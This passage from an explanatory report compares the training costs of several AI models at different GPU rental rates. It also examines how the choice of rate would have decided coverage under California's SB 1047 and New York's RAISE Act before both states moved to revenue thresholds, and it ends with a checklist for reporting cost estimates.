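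Applying the same rates to every model removes this problem.

| Model | Published GPU-hours | At $1.70 | At $2.00 | At $4.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss (United States) | 2.1 million, H100 | $3.6 million | $4.2 million | $9.5 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 (China) | 2.788 million, H800 | $4.7 million | $5.6 million | $12.5 million |
| Apertus-70B (Switzerland) | About 6 million, H200 | $10.2 million | $12.0 million | $27.0 million |
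| Llama 3.1 405B (United States) | 30.84 million, H100 | $52 million | $62 million | $139 million |

gpt-oss, an American model, has the lowest cost in every column, although it activates far fewer parameters per token than V3 and the two are not equivalent products. V3 used only 1.33 times as many hours as gpt-oss, so a modest difference in hourly rates could reverse the order. If DeepSeek's rate was $2.00, gpt-oss was the more expensive run at any rate above $2.66.

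Rates between $1.70 and $4.50 differ by a factor of up to 2.65. Llama used 11 times as many hours as V3, so V3 remains cheaper whichever rates in that range apply to the two models. Apertus used only 2.15 times as many hours as V3, so V3 would still be cheaper if its rate were moderately higher than Apertus's, but not if it were 2.65 times as high. For V3 and gpt-oss, an analyst should compare hours rather than dollars.

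### Cost thresholds in law

Legislators have also used estimated training costs to decide which models a law covers. California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Developers would have had to calculate that cost from "the average market prices of cloud compute at the start of training", according to ETO AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*. The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in 2025 used the same two thresholds and also based the cost on market cloud prices.

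This wording fixed the date of the rate and applied a market rent even to developers that owned their chips. It left the third choice open, because "average market prices" could mean contract prices, on-demand prices or an index of both.

For most models, the choice of rate would not have changed whether the law applied. V3 used about 3% of the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations, and its training would have reached $100 million only at $36 per chip-hour. Llama 3.1 cost $170 million or about $70 million, depending on the rate, but the law would not have covered it at either price because it used only 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

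The cost of a run that just passed 10²⁶ operations depends on efficiency. At 35% utilisation with 16-bit numbers, an H100 cluster needs about 80 million GPU-hours, which would reach the $100 million cost threshold at $1.25 an hour. Every rent in the table at the start of this section is higher, so the threshold would not have excluded any such run.

A more efficient run could have cost more or less than $100 million, depending on the hourly price of an H100. Epoch AI's figures for Grok 4 imply about 49 million H100-hours per 10²⁶ operations, so a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost $100 million at $2.03 an hour.

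| Price used for 49 million H100-hours | Estimated cost | Above $100 million? |
|---|---|---|
| One-year contract, October 2025, $1.70 | $84 million | No |
| On demand, October 2025, $2.20–3.00 | $108–148 million | Yes |
| One-year contract, April 2026, $2.40 | $118 million | Yes |

In October 2025, the same run would have been either exempt or covered, depending on which market's prices the developer averaged. If it had started six months later, the law would have covered it even at contract prices. SB 1047 required only that the developer "reasonably" assess the cost, and a developer near the threshold would have had a good argument for using the lower figure, since large runs normally use contracts.

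The bill had a second pair of thresholds for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further. According to Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, they were 3 × 10²⁵ operations and $10 million. On H100s at 35% utilisation, that much fine-tuning takes about 24 million GPU-hours and costs more than $10 million at any price above about 42 cents an hour, so the cost test was practically redundant for fine-tuning.

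Inside Global Tech also notes that from 2027 a state agency could have changed the computing threshold but not the $100 million cost threshold, which would have risen only with inflation. Because $100 million buys more operations as chips improve, the cost threshold would gradually have become the deciding one, and disputes over the hourly rate would have grown more common.

Both states have since replaced the training-cost test with one based on the developer's revenue. California's SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A committee added a revenue threshold of $100 million to spare smaller start-ups, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The final law raised that threshold to $500 million and reserves its heaviest duties for developers above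 it. New York amended the RAISE Act similarly. The version that takes effect on 1 January 2027 sets the threshold at $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

Revenue appears in a company's accounts, so nobody has to choose an hourly rate. But a start-up with rich investors and few customers could spend several hundred million dollars on one run and still avoid the heaviest duties, whereas SB 1047 would have covered it in full.

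### What an estimate should state

*Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign* is a good example of cost reporting, despite its small budget. It labels its $2.00 rate as an assumption, lists what it leaves out, such as a warm-up period on a shared cluster, and gives an alternative count of 2,146 hours, 6% above the 2,020 it reports. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* is just as clear about hours and exclusions but gives no basis for its rate.

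An estimate of training cost should state:

- the chip and the number of GPU-hours, whether the developer measured them or an analyst calculated them, and whether they include reserved hours that nobody used
- the hourly rate, with its country, date, type of seller and length of contract, and for Chinese prices the tax and exchange rate
- whether the rate is a rent somebody paid, a market rent or an ownership cost, and whether an ownership cost includes finance, buildings and idle time
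- whether the total covers the final run, all the computing or the whole project with staff
- the cost at a second plausible rate, so that readers can see whether the conclusion survives the change
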